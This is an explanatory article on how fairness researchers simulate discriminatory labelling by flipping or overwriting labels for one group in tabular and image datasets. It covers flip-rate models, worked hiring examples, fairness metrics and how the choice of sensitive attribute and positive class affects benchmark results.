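# Simulating discrimination in training data by flipping labels for one group

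## Discrimination as a source of wrong labels

Machine-learning researchers can simulate discrimination by flipping some of the labels, or recorded outcomes, for one group in a dataset of past cases. They then train a model on the altered data and measure how the change affects it. The altered data stand in for the records of biased employers, lenders or police forces. Researchers use them to study how much of a bias a model picks up and whether techniques meant to remove the bias work.

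The models are classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. Each training example pairs a list of features, such as years of experience and a test score, with a label, the recorded answer for that case. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions match the labels as often as possible, without checking whether the labels are right.

### How a wrong label enters the record

Discrimination produces wrong labels most directly when the labels are a biased person's decisions. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives the example of an automated résumé scorer that learns from a biased hiring manager's scores.

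Suppose a firm has 200 past applicants, 100 men and 100 women, and 50 people in each group could do the job well. The manager hired all 50 suitable men but only 20 of the 50 suitable women, and hired nobody else. If a programmer uses "hired" as the label for "suitable", 30 of the 200 labels are wrong, and all 30 mark suitable women as unsuitable.

Sex is the sensitive attribute, the feature that defines the groups being compared, and women are the disadvantaged group. "Suitable" is the positive class, the label coded as 1. The base rate is the share of a group with the positive label. It is 50% for both groups under the correct labels, but 50% for men and 20% for women in the firm's record. The record flips the labels of 30 of the 50 suitable women, a flip rate of 0.6.

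The manager can discriminate without intending to. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assume that the labeller tries to be accurate but is still biased. They extend this idea to procedures such as a written exam.

The other way discrimination can produce wrong labels is through measurement. Courts in the United States use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data record arrests because nobody observes every crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* that an arrest depends on police practice as well as on what the person did, so two people who commit the same offence can get different labels.

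Some differences between groups in a record are real, though, and definitions of label bias differ on whether to count them. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) defines label bias as any statistical dependence of the recorded label on the sensitive attribute, so a record in which two groups truly differ would count as biased. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) use a narrower definition, under which a label is biased if something that should have no bearing on it influenced it. The narrower definition fits the hiring example better, but applying it requires a view of what the label should have been.

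Flipping labels simulates wrong labels, but not missing labels or missing records. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, a problem researchers call selective labels. Blum and Stangl also model records from which suitable members of the disadvantaged group are missing.

### Fairness measures on a small table

Suppose the firm trains a model and applies it to 200 new applicants, again with 50 suitable people in each group.

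| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, model predicts "suitable" | 45 | 30 |
| Suitable, model predicts "unsuitable" | 5 | 20 |
| Unsuitable, model predicts "suitable" | 10 | 5 |
| Unsuitable, model predicts "unsuitable" | 40 | 45 |

The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model predicts to be positive. It is 90% for men (45 of 50) and 60% for women (30 of 50). The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model predicts to be positive. It is 20% for men and 10% for women.

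Three fairness measures use these counts. Demographic parity requires equal shares of positive predictions in each group. The model predicts "suitable" for 55% of men and 35% of women, a gap of 20 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and the gap there is 30 points. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, where the gap is 10 points. Jiang and Nachum credit the first measure to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2012) and the other two to Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2016). Usage varies a little. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, for instance, Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) apply "equal opportunity" to equality of either rate.

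Demographic parity needs only the predictions, but the other two also need labels, and wrong labels distort them. Suppose the biased manager had also labelled the new applicants, rejecting 60% of the suitable women regardless of the model's predictions. Of the 30 suitable women the model picks, 18 would now count as false positives. The false positive rate for women would be 23 of 80, or 29%, against 20% for men. An auditor using those labels would conclude that the model errs in women's favour more often than in men's, when the reverse is true.

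### Four kinds of label noise

Label noise means any labels that differ from the correct ones. Fogliato and colleagues write the chance of an error as a function γ(x, a, y), where a is the person's group, x is their other features and y is their correct label. The four kinds of noise that matter here differ in which of these variables the chance of an error depends on.

Under random noise, every label flips with the same probability η, regardless of x, y or a. Class-dependent noise depends on y alone. Group-dependent noise depends on a, and usually on y too, as in the hiring record. Feature-dependent noise also varies with x, for example when the manager turns away women with a gap in their employment history.

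Random noise that flips each label with probability η is fairly harmless if η is below one half. A model that is wrong on a share r of the correct labels disagrees with the noisy ones at an expected rate of r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η, which equals η + (1 − 2η)r. This rate rises with r, so the most accurate model still has the lowest expected disagreement with the noisy labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey of the theory, makes this preserved ordering the basis for learning from noisy data, given enough examples.

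Wrong labels caused by discrimination can change which model scores higher. The table below compares two models under four ways of spreading 30 wrong labels over the 200 past applicants (30 on average, where chance is involved). One model is perfect, and the other is right about every man but rejects every woman. By the correct labels, the first scores 100% and the second 75%.

| Kind of noise | Whose label is wrong | Agreement with the record: perfect model | Agreement with the record: model that rejects all women |
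|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any applicant, with probability 0.15 | 85% | 67.5% |
| Class-dependent | Any suitable applicant, with probability 0.3 | 85% | 75% |
| Group-dependent | Any suitable woman, with probability 0.6 | 85% | 90% |
| Feature-dependent | Every suitable woman with an employment gap | 85% | 90% |

In the third row, the record holds more rejections than hires among suitable women, so rejecting all of them fits it better. Blum and Stangl describe the same tipping point. It is at a flip rate of 0.5 in this example because the features determine who is suitable. When they don't, the tipping point is lower. If even the best possible classifier is wrong about one person in three, the tipping point in their model is a flip rate of 0.25. The problem in the fourth row is worse and less visible, because a model that rejected exactly the women with employment gaps, along with the unsuitable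 applicants, would match the record completely.

Researchers name these kinds of label noise inconsistently. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses "instance-dependent" for noise that varies with the input. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, put all noise that depends on both features and class into one category, and report that fairness researchers call it either "group-dependent" or "instance-dependent". *Fair-OBNC* (2024) also pairs the two terms. However, they involve very different assumptions. The group-dependent noise of Wang and colleagues needs only two flip rates per group, one for each class, while instance-dependent noise may have a different rate for every person.

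Fogliato and colleagues call this kind of label error "target variable bias" and note that epidemiologists call it "differential outcome misclassification". Noise theorists have a model called constant-partition classification noise, in which each of a fixed number of regions has its own flip rate. Two groups and two classes would make four regions.

### Why researchers simulate, and how

Someone who has only the firm's record would test both models against it and pick the one that rejects all women. More careful testing would not help, because the labels that would expose the mistake do not exist. Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016) write in *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* that with only biased data, they cannot evaluate a classifier against an unbiased truth. Wang and colleagues raise a related problem, that real datasets with known label errors are hard to acquire.

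*ABCFair* (2024) is one exception. It uses a school-performance dataset with two sets of labels, one biased and one treated as unbiased. As models trained on the biased labels became fairer, their accuracy fell when tested against the biased labels but rose when tested against the unbiased ones. The hiring example would predict this kind of reversal, but the result comes from a single dataset.

Simulation supplies the missing labels by construction. The basic recipe has five steps:

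1. Take a dataset with features, a sensitive attribute and a label with two values.
2. Treat its labels as correct. These are the original labels.
3. Set part of the data aside for testing, and change labels in the remaining training part at a chosen rate that depends on the group.
4. Train a model on the corrupted labels, and usually a second one on the original labels for comparison.
5. Compare the predictions with the original labels of the part kept aside.

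Wang and colleagues follow this sequence closely. They keep 20% of each dataset for testing, flip labels only in the other 80%, and average the results over five runs. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, built the same sequence into a software library and repeated it at several levels of injected bias, which no real dataset would allow. The exact flipping rules vary between papers.

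The simulation depends most on step 2. Wick and colleagues openly "declare by fiat" that the labels have no bias, even though they use COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records whose recidivism label they call incomplete. Akpinar and colleagues are stricter, recommending artificial data unless the user thoroughly understands the biases already in the real data.

### Where the practice comes from

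The mathematics of random classification noise predates the interest in fairness. It goes back to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in the 1980s, and theorists later gave each class its own error rate. Blum and Stangl note that the first stage of their model, which produces the correct labels, is formally identical to Angluin and Laird's. But they treat the random flips in that stage as part of the truth, and count only the later flips in the disadvantaged group as mistakes.

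Fairness researchers first changed labels to remove bias. In 2009, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed "massaging" biased data by relabelling some people before training. In 2016, Fish and colleagues instead changed labels to simulate bias. They added a random attribute to each dataset, used it to assign half the people to a protected group, and flipped each positive label in that group to negative with probability 0.2. They then measured the share of the group's original positives that a trained model still labelled positive. On US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000, this share was 46% for logistic regression and 27% for a support vector machine.

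That count is a true positive rate, so a model that labelled everybody positive would score 100%. Fish and colleagues therefore meant it to be used alongside accuracy and parity. They claimed only that random flips are a mild form of bias, and that an algorithm that cannot handle them is unlikely to handle anything harder.

The idea spread between 2019 and 2021. Wick and colleagues used Fish and colleagues' strategy to dispute the belief that fairness must reduce accuracy. Blum and Stangl proved conditions under which a fairness constraint can undo one-sided flips, and Wang and colleagues gave each group and class its own flip rate. Jiang and Nachum worked on the same problem without flips. They assumed that the biased labels stay as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias permits.

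*Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) describes flipping labels for certain demographic groups as the typical way to model label bias. Terminology is still fragmented, however, so papers can miss earlier work. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) corrupts up to 60% of the labels inside minority subgroups and leaves the other groups clean. It presents this as a previously overlooked challenge, although Fish and colleagues had flipped labels in only one group ten years earlier.

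## How the labels are flipped

The rules for corrupting labels look different from paper to paper, but two choices define nearly all of them: whose labels can change, and how likely a change is in each direction.

### Two probabilities for each group

Wang and colleagues set out the general model, in which each group has two flip rates. The rate d (for "down") is the probability that a positive label in the group becomes negative, and u (for "up") is the probability that a negative label becomes positive. In the hiring record, d is 0.6 for women and the other three rates are zero.

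The two rates determine what happens to the group's base rate. Suppose a share p of the group has positive original labels. A person can then end up with a positive label in two ways. Either the original label was positive and stayed positive, which covers a share p(1 − d) of the group, or it was negative and flipped, which covers (1 − p)u. The observed base rate p′ is therefore, on average,

p′ = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)u = u + (1 − d − u)p.

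For the women in the hiring record, p is 0.5, d is 0.6 and u is 0, so p′ comes to 0.2, as before.

The factor 1 − d − u measures how strongly the new labels depend on the old ones. It is the probability of a positive new label for people whose original label was positive, 1 − d, minus the probability for people whose original label was negative, u. If d + u equals 1, the new label is unrelated to the old one, and if d + u is greater than 1, a positive new label is evidence that the original was negative. Wang and colleagues rule out both cases by keeping d + u below 1.

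Some of the rates Wang and colleagues use come close to the limit. For men in Adult, the census dataset about incomes above $50,000, they set u to 0.35 and d to 0.55. The formula then puts the men's observed base rate between 35% and 45%, whatever it was originally. For women they set u to 0.45 and d to 0.15, which gives a range of 45% to 85%. On any dataset, these rates would therefore leave women with at least as large a share of positive labels as men. Wang and colleagues wanted a diverse set of rates, and chose them mainly so that the baseline models would give meaningful results for comparison. They reuse the two pairs for white and black students in a law-school dataset. The rates make sense as a stress test for a training method, but they don't describe any particular employer or school.

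### From rates to a corrupted dataset

In pseudocode, a typical experiment looks like this:

```
for seed in 1, 2, ..., R:
    start the random generator with seed
    split the data into a training part and a test part
    for each person i in the training part:
        if y[i] is positive: rate = d[group[i]]
        else:                rate = u[group[i]]
        draw a random number r between 0 and 1
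        if r < rate: new_y[i] = the opposite of y[i]
        else:        new_y[i] = y[i]
    train one model on y and another on new_y
    score both models on the test part, using y
report the mean and standard deviation over the R runs
```

The seed is a number that fixes the random draws, so anyone who reuses it with the same program gets the same split and the same flips. A different seed changes whose labels are flipped, so repeating the experiment with several seeds shows how much a result depends on which people were selected. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, train each model ten times with different seeds. They also corrupt the validation data, which researchers set aside for tuning a model, so they don't use clean labels for tuning either.

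Chance affects the share of labels flipped most in small groups. The German credit dataset has 1,000 people, of whom about 110 are 25 or younger and have a good credit rating. If 80% of the data goes into training and d is 0.2 for the young, the procedure flips about 18 labels on average, but 14 or 21 would not be unusual.

Flipping a fixed number of labels removes this source of variation. Cleanlab's *noise generation*, a documentation page for a Python library, describes a function that multiplies each flip rate by the size of the class, rounds the result, and changes exactly that many labels. The user supplies the rates as a matrix with one column for each original class, and the entries in each column add up to 1. With two classes, the column for positives holds 1 − d and d, and the column for negatives holds u and 1 − u. The same matrix applies to everyone in the data, so a researcher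 who wants group-dependent noise has to call the function once for each group. The function still picks which labels to flip at random, so the researcher still needs to repeat the runs.

### Flips in one direction

The simplest rule sets every rate to zero except one. In Blum and Stangl's version, which they call "labeling bias", each positive label in the disadvantaged group becomes negative with probability ν. So d equals ν, and the group's base rate falls from p to (1 − ν)p. Ceccon and colleagues use the same rule, call the rate the "flip factor", f, and test values of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. At f = 1, every label in the disadvantaged group is negative, so the labels carry no information about who in the group deserved a positive one. Blum and Stangl's definition of recovery from bias excludes this case by requiring ν to be below 1.

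Flipping labels in only one direction matches the behaviour of the biased hiring manager, whose mistakes all went against suitable women. It also matches missed diagnoses. Two of Ceccon and colleagues' datasets consist of medical images, and for these they count "condition present" as the favourable label because it can bring medical attention.

When the positive label is the unfavorable one, changing labels from negative to positive harms the group. *Fair-OBNC* uses a dataset of applications to open a bank account, in which "positive" means fraud. One of its three conditions flips only the negative labels of applicants aged 50 or over, so some honest older applicants are labeled as fraudulent.

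Some one-sided flips are applied to a class rather than to a separate group. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) uses images of handwritten 4s and 9s and changes the label of 20% of the 9s, about 1,190 images, to "4". The paper treats the 9s as the subgroup with more label errors, but here the group and the class are the same, so the noise is class-dependent. In the hiring record, a model can learn from the men what a correctly labelled suitable applicant looks like, whereas this experiment has no second group of 9s with correct labels.

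A low base rate alone can't reveal that labels have flipped. Take a group that is 40% positive. Flipping a fifth of its positive labels brings the base rate down to 32%, but so does deleting about 29% of the positive cases and leaving every remaining label correct. Blum and Stangl's fullest model allows both. It keeps each positive case in the disadvantaged group with probability β⁺ and each negative case with probability β⁻, and then flips the surviving positives with probability ν. The observed base rate becomes

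p′ = β⁺p(1 − ν) / (β⁺p + β⁻(1 − p)).

If half the positives disappear from the same group, all the negatives stay and ν is 0.2, the base rate drops to 20%.

### Flips in both directions

When flips are symmetric, d and u have the same value e within a group. The formula then simplifies to p′ = p + e(1 − 2p), which moves the base rate towards 50%. On balance, a group gains positive labels if fewer than half of its labels were positive, and loses them if more than half were.

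In one experiment, Wang and colleagues apply symmetric flips at a rate of 0.3 to the women in Adult. By Ceccon and colleagues' count, 11.4% of the women and 31.3% of the men in that dataset earn more than $50,000. The flips make the women's labels much less reliable, but they would also raise the share of women with the high-income label to about 34.5%, which is higher than the share of men.

Symmetric flips therefore suit cases where one group is measured carelessly. Wang and colleagues give the example of a disease that doctors diagnose less reliably in women. Symmetric flips describe this well if healthy and sick women are equally likely to be misdiagnosed. They are a poor model of a manager who thinks less of women, because that manager's mistakes would mostly be in one direction.

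When positive labels are rare, symmetric flips are almost the same as flips from negative to positive. In the bank-account data, only about 1.15% of applications are fraudulent. *Fair-OBNC* tests flips of positives only, of negatives only and of both, at rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. At 20%, flipping only the negatives raises the recorded fraud rate among older applicants from about 1.15% to 20.9%, and flipping both classes raises it to 20.7%. Either way, roughly 95% of the fraud labels in that group are false. As these figures would suggest, the two conditions led to very similar results in *Fair-OBNC*. *GFLC* (2025) reuses the set-up to test another repair method and keeps only the version that flips both.

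### Overwriting is not flipping

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use two rules that each overwrite labels with a fixed value. Unlike a flip, which always reverses a label, an overwrite leaves the label unchanged if it already has that value.

The "positive bias" rule sets the label of each member of one group to positive with probability t. This is called the protected group, although it benefits from the rule if a positive label is a good outcome. Only negative labels can change, so if the group's original base rate is p, the rule changes a share t(1 − p) of its labels and raises the base rate to p + t(1 − p). For example, if 90% of the group's labels are already positive, setting t to 0.2 would change only 2% of them. In the general model, u equals t for this group and every other rate is zero.

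The "balanced bias" rule does the same and also sets the label of each person outside the favoured group to negative with probability t, so d equals t and u is zero for those people.

Positive bias fits favouritism, such as a university that admits some applicants who fall short because their parents studied there and judges everybody else correctly. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues illustrate positive bias with a court system that classes African-American offenders as high-risk more often than white offenders. The positive label is harmful in this case, so the same rule simulates mistreatment. Their example of the balanced rule is a selection process that prefers men, which both selects more men and rejects more women.

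Whether overwriting labels gives the favoured group a visible advantage depends on each group's initial share of positive labels. In the biodeg dataset, 5% of the favoured group has positive labels, against 39% of everybody else. Positive bias at a rate of 0.2 lifts the favoured group to 24%, which only narrows the gap. The favoured group pulls ahead when the rate exceeds about 0.36.

### The rules on one example

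The differences between the rules are easiest to see when the groups start out equal. This example applies each rule at a rate of 0.2 to two groups of 1,000 people, each with 400 positive and 600 negative labels. The resulting counts are averages.

| Rule | Labels changed | Base rate, disadvantaged group | Base rate, other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| One-sided flips in the disadvantaged group | 80 | 32% | 40% |
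| Symmetric flips in the disadvantaged group | 200 | 44% | 40% |
| Overwriting towards positive in the other group | 120 | 40% | 52% |
| Balanced overwriting | 200 | 32% | 52% |

At a rate of 0.2, the disadvantaged group can end up anywhere from 4 points ahead to 20 points behind, depending on how the labels are flipped. Symmetric flips and balanced overwriting each change 200 of the 2,000 labels but produce gaps in opposite directions.

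The type of flip also affects how reliable a positive label is. After one-sided flips, all 320 people in the disadvantaged group who still have a positive label deserve it. After symmetric flips, 440 people in the group have one, and 120 of them (27%) don't deserve it, so an employer who hired everyone with a positive label would hire those 120 unsuitable people.

### Conditions on several features

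Flipping labels based on a single group attribute may not capture some kinds of discrimination. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) criticise earlier work, including that of Wang and colleagues, for flipping labels at random within groups and neglecting errors that depend on combinations of features. Their benchmark of 15 datasets adds several rules.

| Rule | Whose labels can flip | Example |
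|---|---|---|
| Conditional | People who meet one condition | Patients in low-income areas with little access to health care |
| Correlated | People who meet two conditions at once | Patients who are elderly and live in a low-income area |
| Concatenated | People who meet at least one of two conditions | Colleges with many veterans or with extreme admission rates |
| Temporal | Everyone, at a rate that depends on time | Loan records that staff typed in by hand ten years ago |

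The conditional, correlated and concatenated rules all fit the model with two rates per group. They differ in how they define the group, but the flips within it are as random as before. The definition greatly affects the group's size. In a dataset about unemployment, 4.4% of people meet conditions on both race and migration status, and 35.5% meet at least one of the two. In a dataset about income, 69% of people meet at least one condition, so most of the population is in the group with unreliable labels.

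Temporal noise needs more than two rates. In its linear form, the probability of a flip at time t is

P(t) = P_min + (P_max − P_min) × |t − t_ref| / (t_max − t_min),

where t_ref is a reference date, such as that of the newest record. If P_min is 0.05 and P_max is 0.25, a record halfway along the scale has a flip probability of 0.15. Jackson and colleagues also allow the rate to follow an exponential or logarithmic curve. In their experiment on hospital readmissions they replace the date with the patient's age, so older patients get more wrong labels. The rule then describes a prejudice that grows stronger with age, which no division into two groups could reproduce exactly.

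Most of their experiments with targeted noise use what they call "biased noise", which flips labels only for people who meet one criterion, at a different rate for each class. This is Wang and colleagues' model with both rates set to zero outside the chosen group. In the dataset on high blood pressure, only the labels of poor people who have high blood pressure can change, so the flips go in one direction, consistent with missed diagnoses among the poor. Other criteria in the benchmark, such as having a high heart rate or not answering a survey question, have little to do with discrimination.

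### Why rates from different papers don't compare

Jackson and colleagues apply a noise rate of 30% within the chosen subgroup, which changes only about 7% of the labels in the whole dataset. The figure ranges from 5.7% for a dataset where the subgroup makes up 19% of the rows to 9.99% where it makes up a third. "30% biased noise" therefore changes far fewer labels than "30% random noise" would.

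The general formula for the share of a dataset that changes is

g × [pd + (1 − p)u],

where g is the group's share of the data. The table applies this formula to datasets from several papers, at a nominal rate of 0.2 throughout. It uses the published group sizes and base rates, and takes the two age groups in the fraud data to be equally large.

| Rule and dataset | Share of the group's labels changed | Share of all labels changed |
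|---|---|---|
| Ceccon and colleagues: positives flipped, women in Adult | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Wang and colleagues: symmetric flips, women in Adult | 20% | 6.4% |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues: positive bias, biodeg | 19% | 2.9% |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues: positive bias, ads | 13% | 10% |
| *Fair-OBNC*: positives flipped, bank-account fraud | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| *Fair-OBNC*: negatives flipped, bank-account fraud | 20% | 10% |

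At a rate of 0.2, symmetric flips change about nine times as many labels as one-sided flips do for the same women in the same dataset. Within *Fair-OBNC* alone, the number of labels changed differs more than eightyfold between two conditions at the same rate. If flipping positives at 20% barely affects a model there, it is probably because very few labels change.

Papers also differ in which labels they count when they report the percentage flipped. Ceccon and colleagues flip 20% of the positive labels in the disadvantaged group. The dataset-wide figures that Jackson and colleagues report match 30% of all labels in the subgroup, positive and negative. If half of a subgroup's labels were positive and only those could be flipped, changing 30% of all its labels would require flipping 60% of the positive ones.

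An injected rate includes only the errors that the researcher adds. According to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, CMNIST, an image benchmark, contains 25% wrong labels by design. Adding symmetric flips at a rate of 0.2 would bring the total to 35% rather than 45%, because some flips would correct labels that were already wrong.

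## Choosing the sensitive attribute and the positive class

To flip labels for one group, a researcher needs flip rates, a column that divides people into groups, and a label to treat as positive. Fairness benchmarks have a customary group column and positive label. For other standard datasets, the researcher has to choose both, and a careless choice can make the simulated discrimination shrink the gap between two groups.

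### Benchmarks with a customary group and outcome

Ceccon and colleagues make the customary choices for all seven of their datasets. Adult appears twice in the table because they use two sensitive attributes for it.

| Dataset | Advantaged and disadvantaged group | Positive label | Base rate, advantaged | Base rate, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men, women | Income above $50,000 | 31% | 11% |
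| Adult | Married, not married or divorced | Income above $50,000 | 45% | 7% |
| COMPAS | White, African-American | No reoffence | 61% | 48% |
| Crime | White, other | Low violent crime rate | 73% | 18% |
| Folktables | White, other | Employed | 57% | 50% |
| German credit | Over 25, 25 or younger | Good credit risk | 73% | 58% |
| NIH (chest images) | Men, women | Disease present | 41% | 40% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin images) | Light skin, dark skin | Condition present | 28% | 19% |

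The positive label is always the one that Ceccon and colleagues associate with better treatment, such as a loan, medical attention or less policing. The advantaged group starts with the higher base rate in every row, so flipping positive labels in the disadvantaged group widens an existing gap.

How much label flipping widens the gap in positive-label rates between the groups depends on the dataset. Flipping a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels would raise the gap from about 1 point to 9 in the chest images, and from 55 points to 59 in the crime data.

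### Arbitrary choices in standard datasets

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues wanted to use more datasets than fairness studies usually do, so they took nine from OpenML, a public repository. For standard datasets, they choose the positive class and a two-valued attribute arbitrarily.

Some of the resulting protected groups are odd because their members are not people. The rows are websites in the phishing dataset and chemicals in biodeg. In monks1, an artificial puzzle, the rows are robots, and the only features with two values are whether the robot smiles and whether it wears a tie, so one of these is presumably the sensitive attribute. The paper gives the size of each protected group but does not name the feature that defines it.

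Whether a dataset counts as "standard" depends partly on whether the researcher adopts the customary sensitive attribute. The "bank" dataset, for example, comes from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, and its label records whether a client took out a term deposit. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) uses the same source as a fairness dataset, with age as the sensitive attribute.

### When injected bias closes a gap

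If the sensitive attribute and positive class are chosen arbitrarily, the group that the simulated bias favours can start with a lower share of positive labels. In the bank dataset, 24% of the protected group has positive labels, compared with 43% of everyone else. The balanced rule overwrites labels in favour of the protected group and against everyone else, so at low overwriting rates it brings the two groups' shares closer together.

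If the protected group starts D behind, its deficit after balanced overwriting at rate t is, on average,

D(1 − t) − t.

The deficit reaches zero when the rate t equals D / (1 + D). For bank, D is 0.19, so the groups are level at a rate of about 0.16. For biodeg, where the base rates are 5% and 39%, D is 0.34, so they are level at about 0.25. Above those rates, the protected group is ahead.

The table below shows how both datasets change as the rate rises. The last column shows what would happen in the bank dataset if the other label were positive. All the figures are calculated from the base rates that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published, and are not results of their experiments.

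| Overwrite rate | Protected group in bank | Protected group in biodeg | Protected group in bank, other label positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 points behind | 34 points behind | 19 points ahead |
| 0.1 | 7 behind | 21 behind | 27 ahead |
| 0.2 | 5 ahead | 7 behind | 35 ahead |
| 0.3 | 17 ahead | 6 ahead | 43 ahead |
| 0.4 | 29 ahead | 20 ahead | 51 ahead |

At a rate of 0.2, the same rule on the same rows leaves the protected group either 5 or 35 points ahead, depending on a choice that the method treats as arbitrary. The protected group's lead matches its original deficit at a rate of about 0.32 in bank and about 0.51 in biodeg.

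These two datasets are typical. In six of the nine, the protected group has a lower rate of positive labels before any are flipped, with gaps ranging from 2 points in monks1 to 35 in sick, a dataset about thyroid disease. At low flip rates, a model trained on the corrupted labels could therefore come closer to demographic parity than one trained on the original labels. A reader who sees only the parity scores might conclude that the model resists bias, when the added bias had made the labels more equal between the groups.

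Real discrimination can also narrow the gap in outcomes between two groups. If an employer is prejudiced against the better-qualified group, the hiring record may show equal rates for both. This case is worth simulating, but researchers should choose it deliberately and report it separately, because averaging it with cases where the gap widens would hide both effects.

One way to avoid the problem is to make the groups equal before flipping labels. *Fair-OBNC* does this by shuffling the age column in its bank-account data, so that each applicant gets a random age group. Any difference between the groups' labels after flipping is then due to the flips or chance.

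The drawback is that age is no longer related to the other features. Classifiers trained to predict the age group from them did no better than guessing. In real data, other features often reveal a person's group, and *Fair-OBNC* acknowledges that its strategy of ignoring the sensitive attribute would not work in such cases.

### What swapping the positive class does

Switching which label is called positive does not change any prediction or any person's outcome. But it turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa, so it can greatly change a fairness score.

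The firm's model from the first section picked 45 of 50 suitable men and 30 of 50 suitable women. Predictive equality is a fairness measure that requires equal false positive rates. With "suitable" as the positive class, those rates are 20% for men and 10% for women, a gap of 10 points. If "unsuitable" is the positive class instead, a false positive is a suitable applicant whom the model rejects, so the rates are 10% for men and 40% for women, a gap of 30 points.

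| Measure | Gap with "suitable" positive | Gap with "unsuitable" positive |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive equality | 10 points | 30 points |
| Equal opportunity | 30 points | 10 points |
| Equalized odds (larger of the two gaps) | 30 points | 30 points |
| Demographic parity | 20 points | 20 points |

Swapping the positive and negative classes turns predictive equality into equal opportunity, and vice versa. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) also reports that both measures are symmetric with respect to the two groups but not the two classes. It finds that each measure takes very few distinct values when the class it depends on is rare. In biodeg, only about eight chemicals in the protected group have a positive label. Even if all eight were in the test data, the group's true positive rate could change only in steps of 12 or 13 percentage points.

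Swapping the positive and negative classes leaves the size of a demographic parity gap unchanged only when the researcher measures it as a difference. *Fair-OBNC* uses a ratio. It divides the lower of the two groups' shares of positive predictions by the higher, so 1 means parity. Its models flag the riskiest 1% of applications as fraud. Suppose a model flags 1.5% of older applicants and 0.5% of younger ones. The ratio is 0.33, a large disparity. If the positive class were "honest" instead of "fraud", the shares would be 98.5% and 99.5%, and the ratio would be 0.99.

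The swap also changes which harm the measure detects. In the hiring example, before the swap, predictive equality compares how often unsuitable men and women get picked, while after the swap it compares how often suitable men and women get turned away. A researcher studying discrimination against women would want the second comparison.

COMPAS shows the same thing with real data. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) describes findings that the COMPAS risk score gave Black defendants a much higher false positive rate than white defendants, and a lower false negative rate. "Positive" there means high risk, so false positives are people labelled high-risk who did not reoffend. Under the coding that Ceccon and colleagues use, where "no reoffence" is positive, the same people are false negatives. Predictive equality compares false positive rates, so after recoding it would no longer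 measure the error that made COMPAS controversial.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates came to look like a general standard of fairness because, in the COMPAS case, the group with the higher rate of positive labels was also the disadvantaged group. Lowering that group's false positive rate happened to help it. When a positive prediction brings a benefit, the same requirement could mean raising the threshold for Black defendants and helping fewer of them.

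Even when a label is well understood, which error does harm depends on what people do with the prediction. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing models, recommends comparing false positives when the model triggers a punishment and false negatives when it triggers help. *Case Study* (2020) describes the second kind of use, where a model predicts who will reoffend so that social services can reach them first. A false positive there gives someone help they may not have needed, while a false negative leaves someone who will reoffend without help. No decision depends on the prediction for robots with ties, so there is no basis for preferring one error measure to another.

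In their method, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use "positive" for a harmful label in the court example and a beneficial one in the hiring example. They note that a positive label is not always a good outcome but do not expect this to affect their conclusions.

Their results partly support this expectation. They show detailed results only for predictive equality, but report that equal opportunity and their other measures led to the same conclusions. Swapping the positive and negative classes turns predictive equality into equal opportunity and vice versa, so the choice of positive class apparently mattered little when they scored the models. The choice still affects the injection. Under the balanced rule, swapping the classes has the same effect as favouring the other group. The last column of the bank table shows that this can produce a very different gap.

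### Choices based on documented disparities

For each of their 15 datasets, Jackson and colleagues pick a subgroup that earlier research has linked to disparities or unreliable data, such as poor people, veterans or people who left questions unanswered. They also set the main direction of the label flips separately for each dataset.

Two of Jackson and colleagues' health datasets show why the direction of the flips needs its own justification. In both, a positive label means that the person has the disease. For high blood pressure, they flip positive labels to negative to imitate missed diagnoses among the poor. For diabetes, they mostly flip negative labels to positive among people with a high body mass index, reasoning that clinicians may be too quick to assume diabetes in overweight patients and rarely reverse a confirmed diagnosis. Always flipping positives to negatives would simulate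 the wrong mistake for diabetes.

If the direction of the flips is set separately for each dataset, the positive label also doesn't have to be the favorable one. Flips for the chosen racial subgroup go mainly from positive to negative in the income data and from negative to positive in the unemployment data, which makes the subgroup look worse off in both.

Evidence that poor patients receive worse care is a reason to study errors in their labels, but it does not establish how many labels are wrong. Jackson and colleagues chose their 30% rate to give a strong enough signal without overwhelming the data. Their assumptions about who is affected and how are therefore more plausible than arbitrary ones, but the 30% rate is not an estimate of how common these errors are.

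### Problems with the benchmarks

Customary choices can also be poor. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness and found more than 200 datasets, but a few dominated. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German credit in 35. They conclude that none of the three is well suited to be a general-purpose benchmark.

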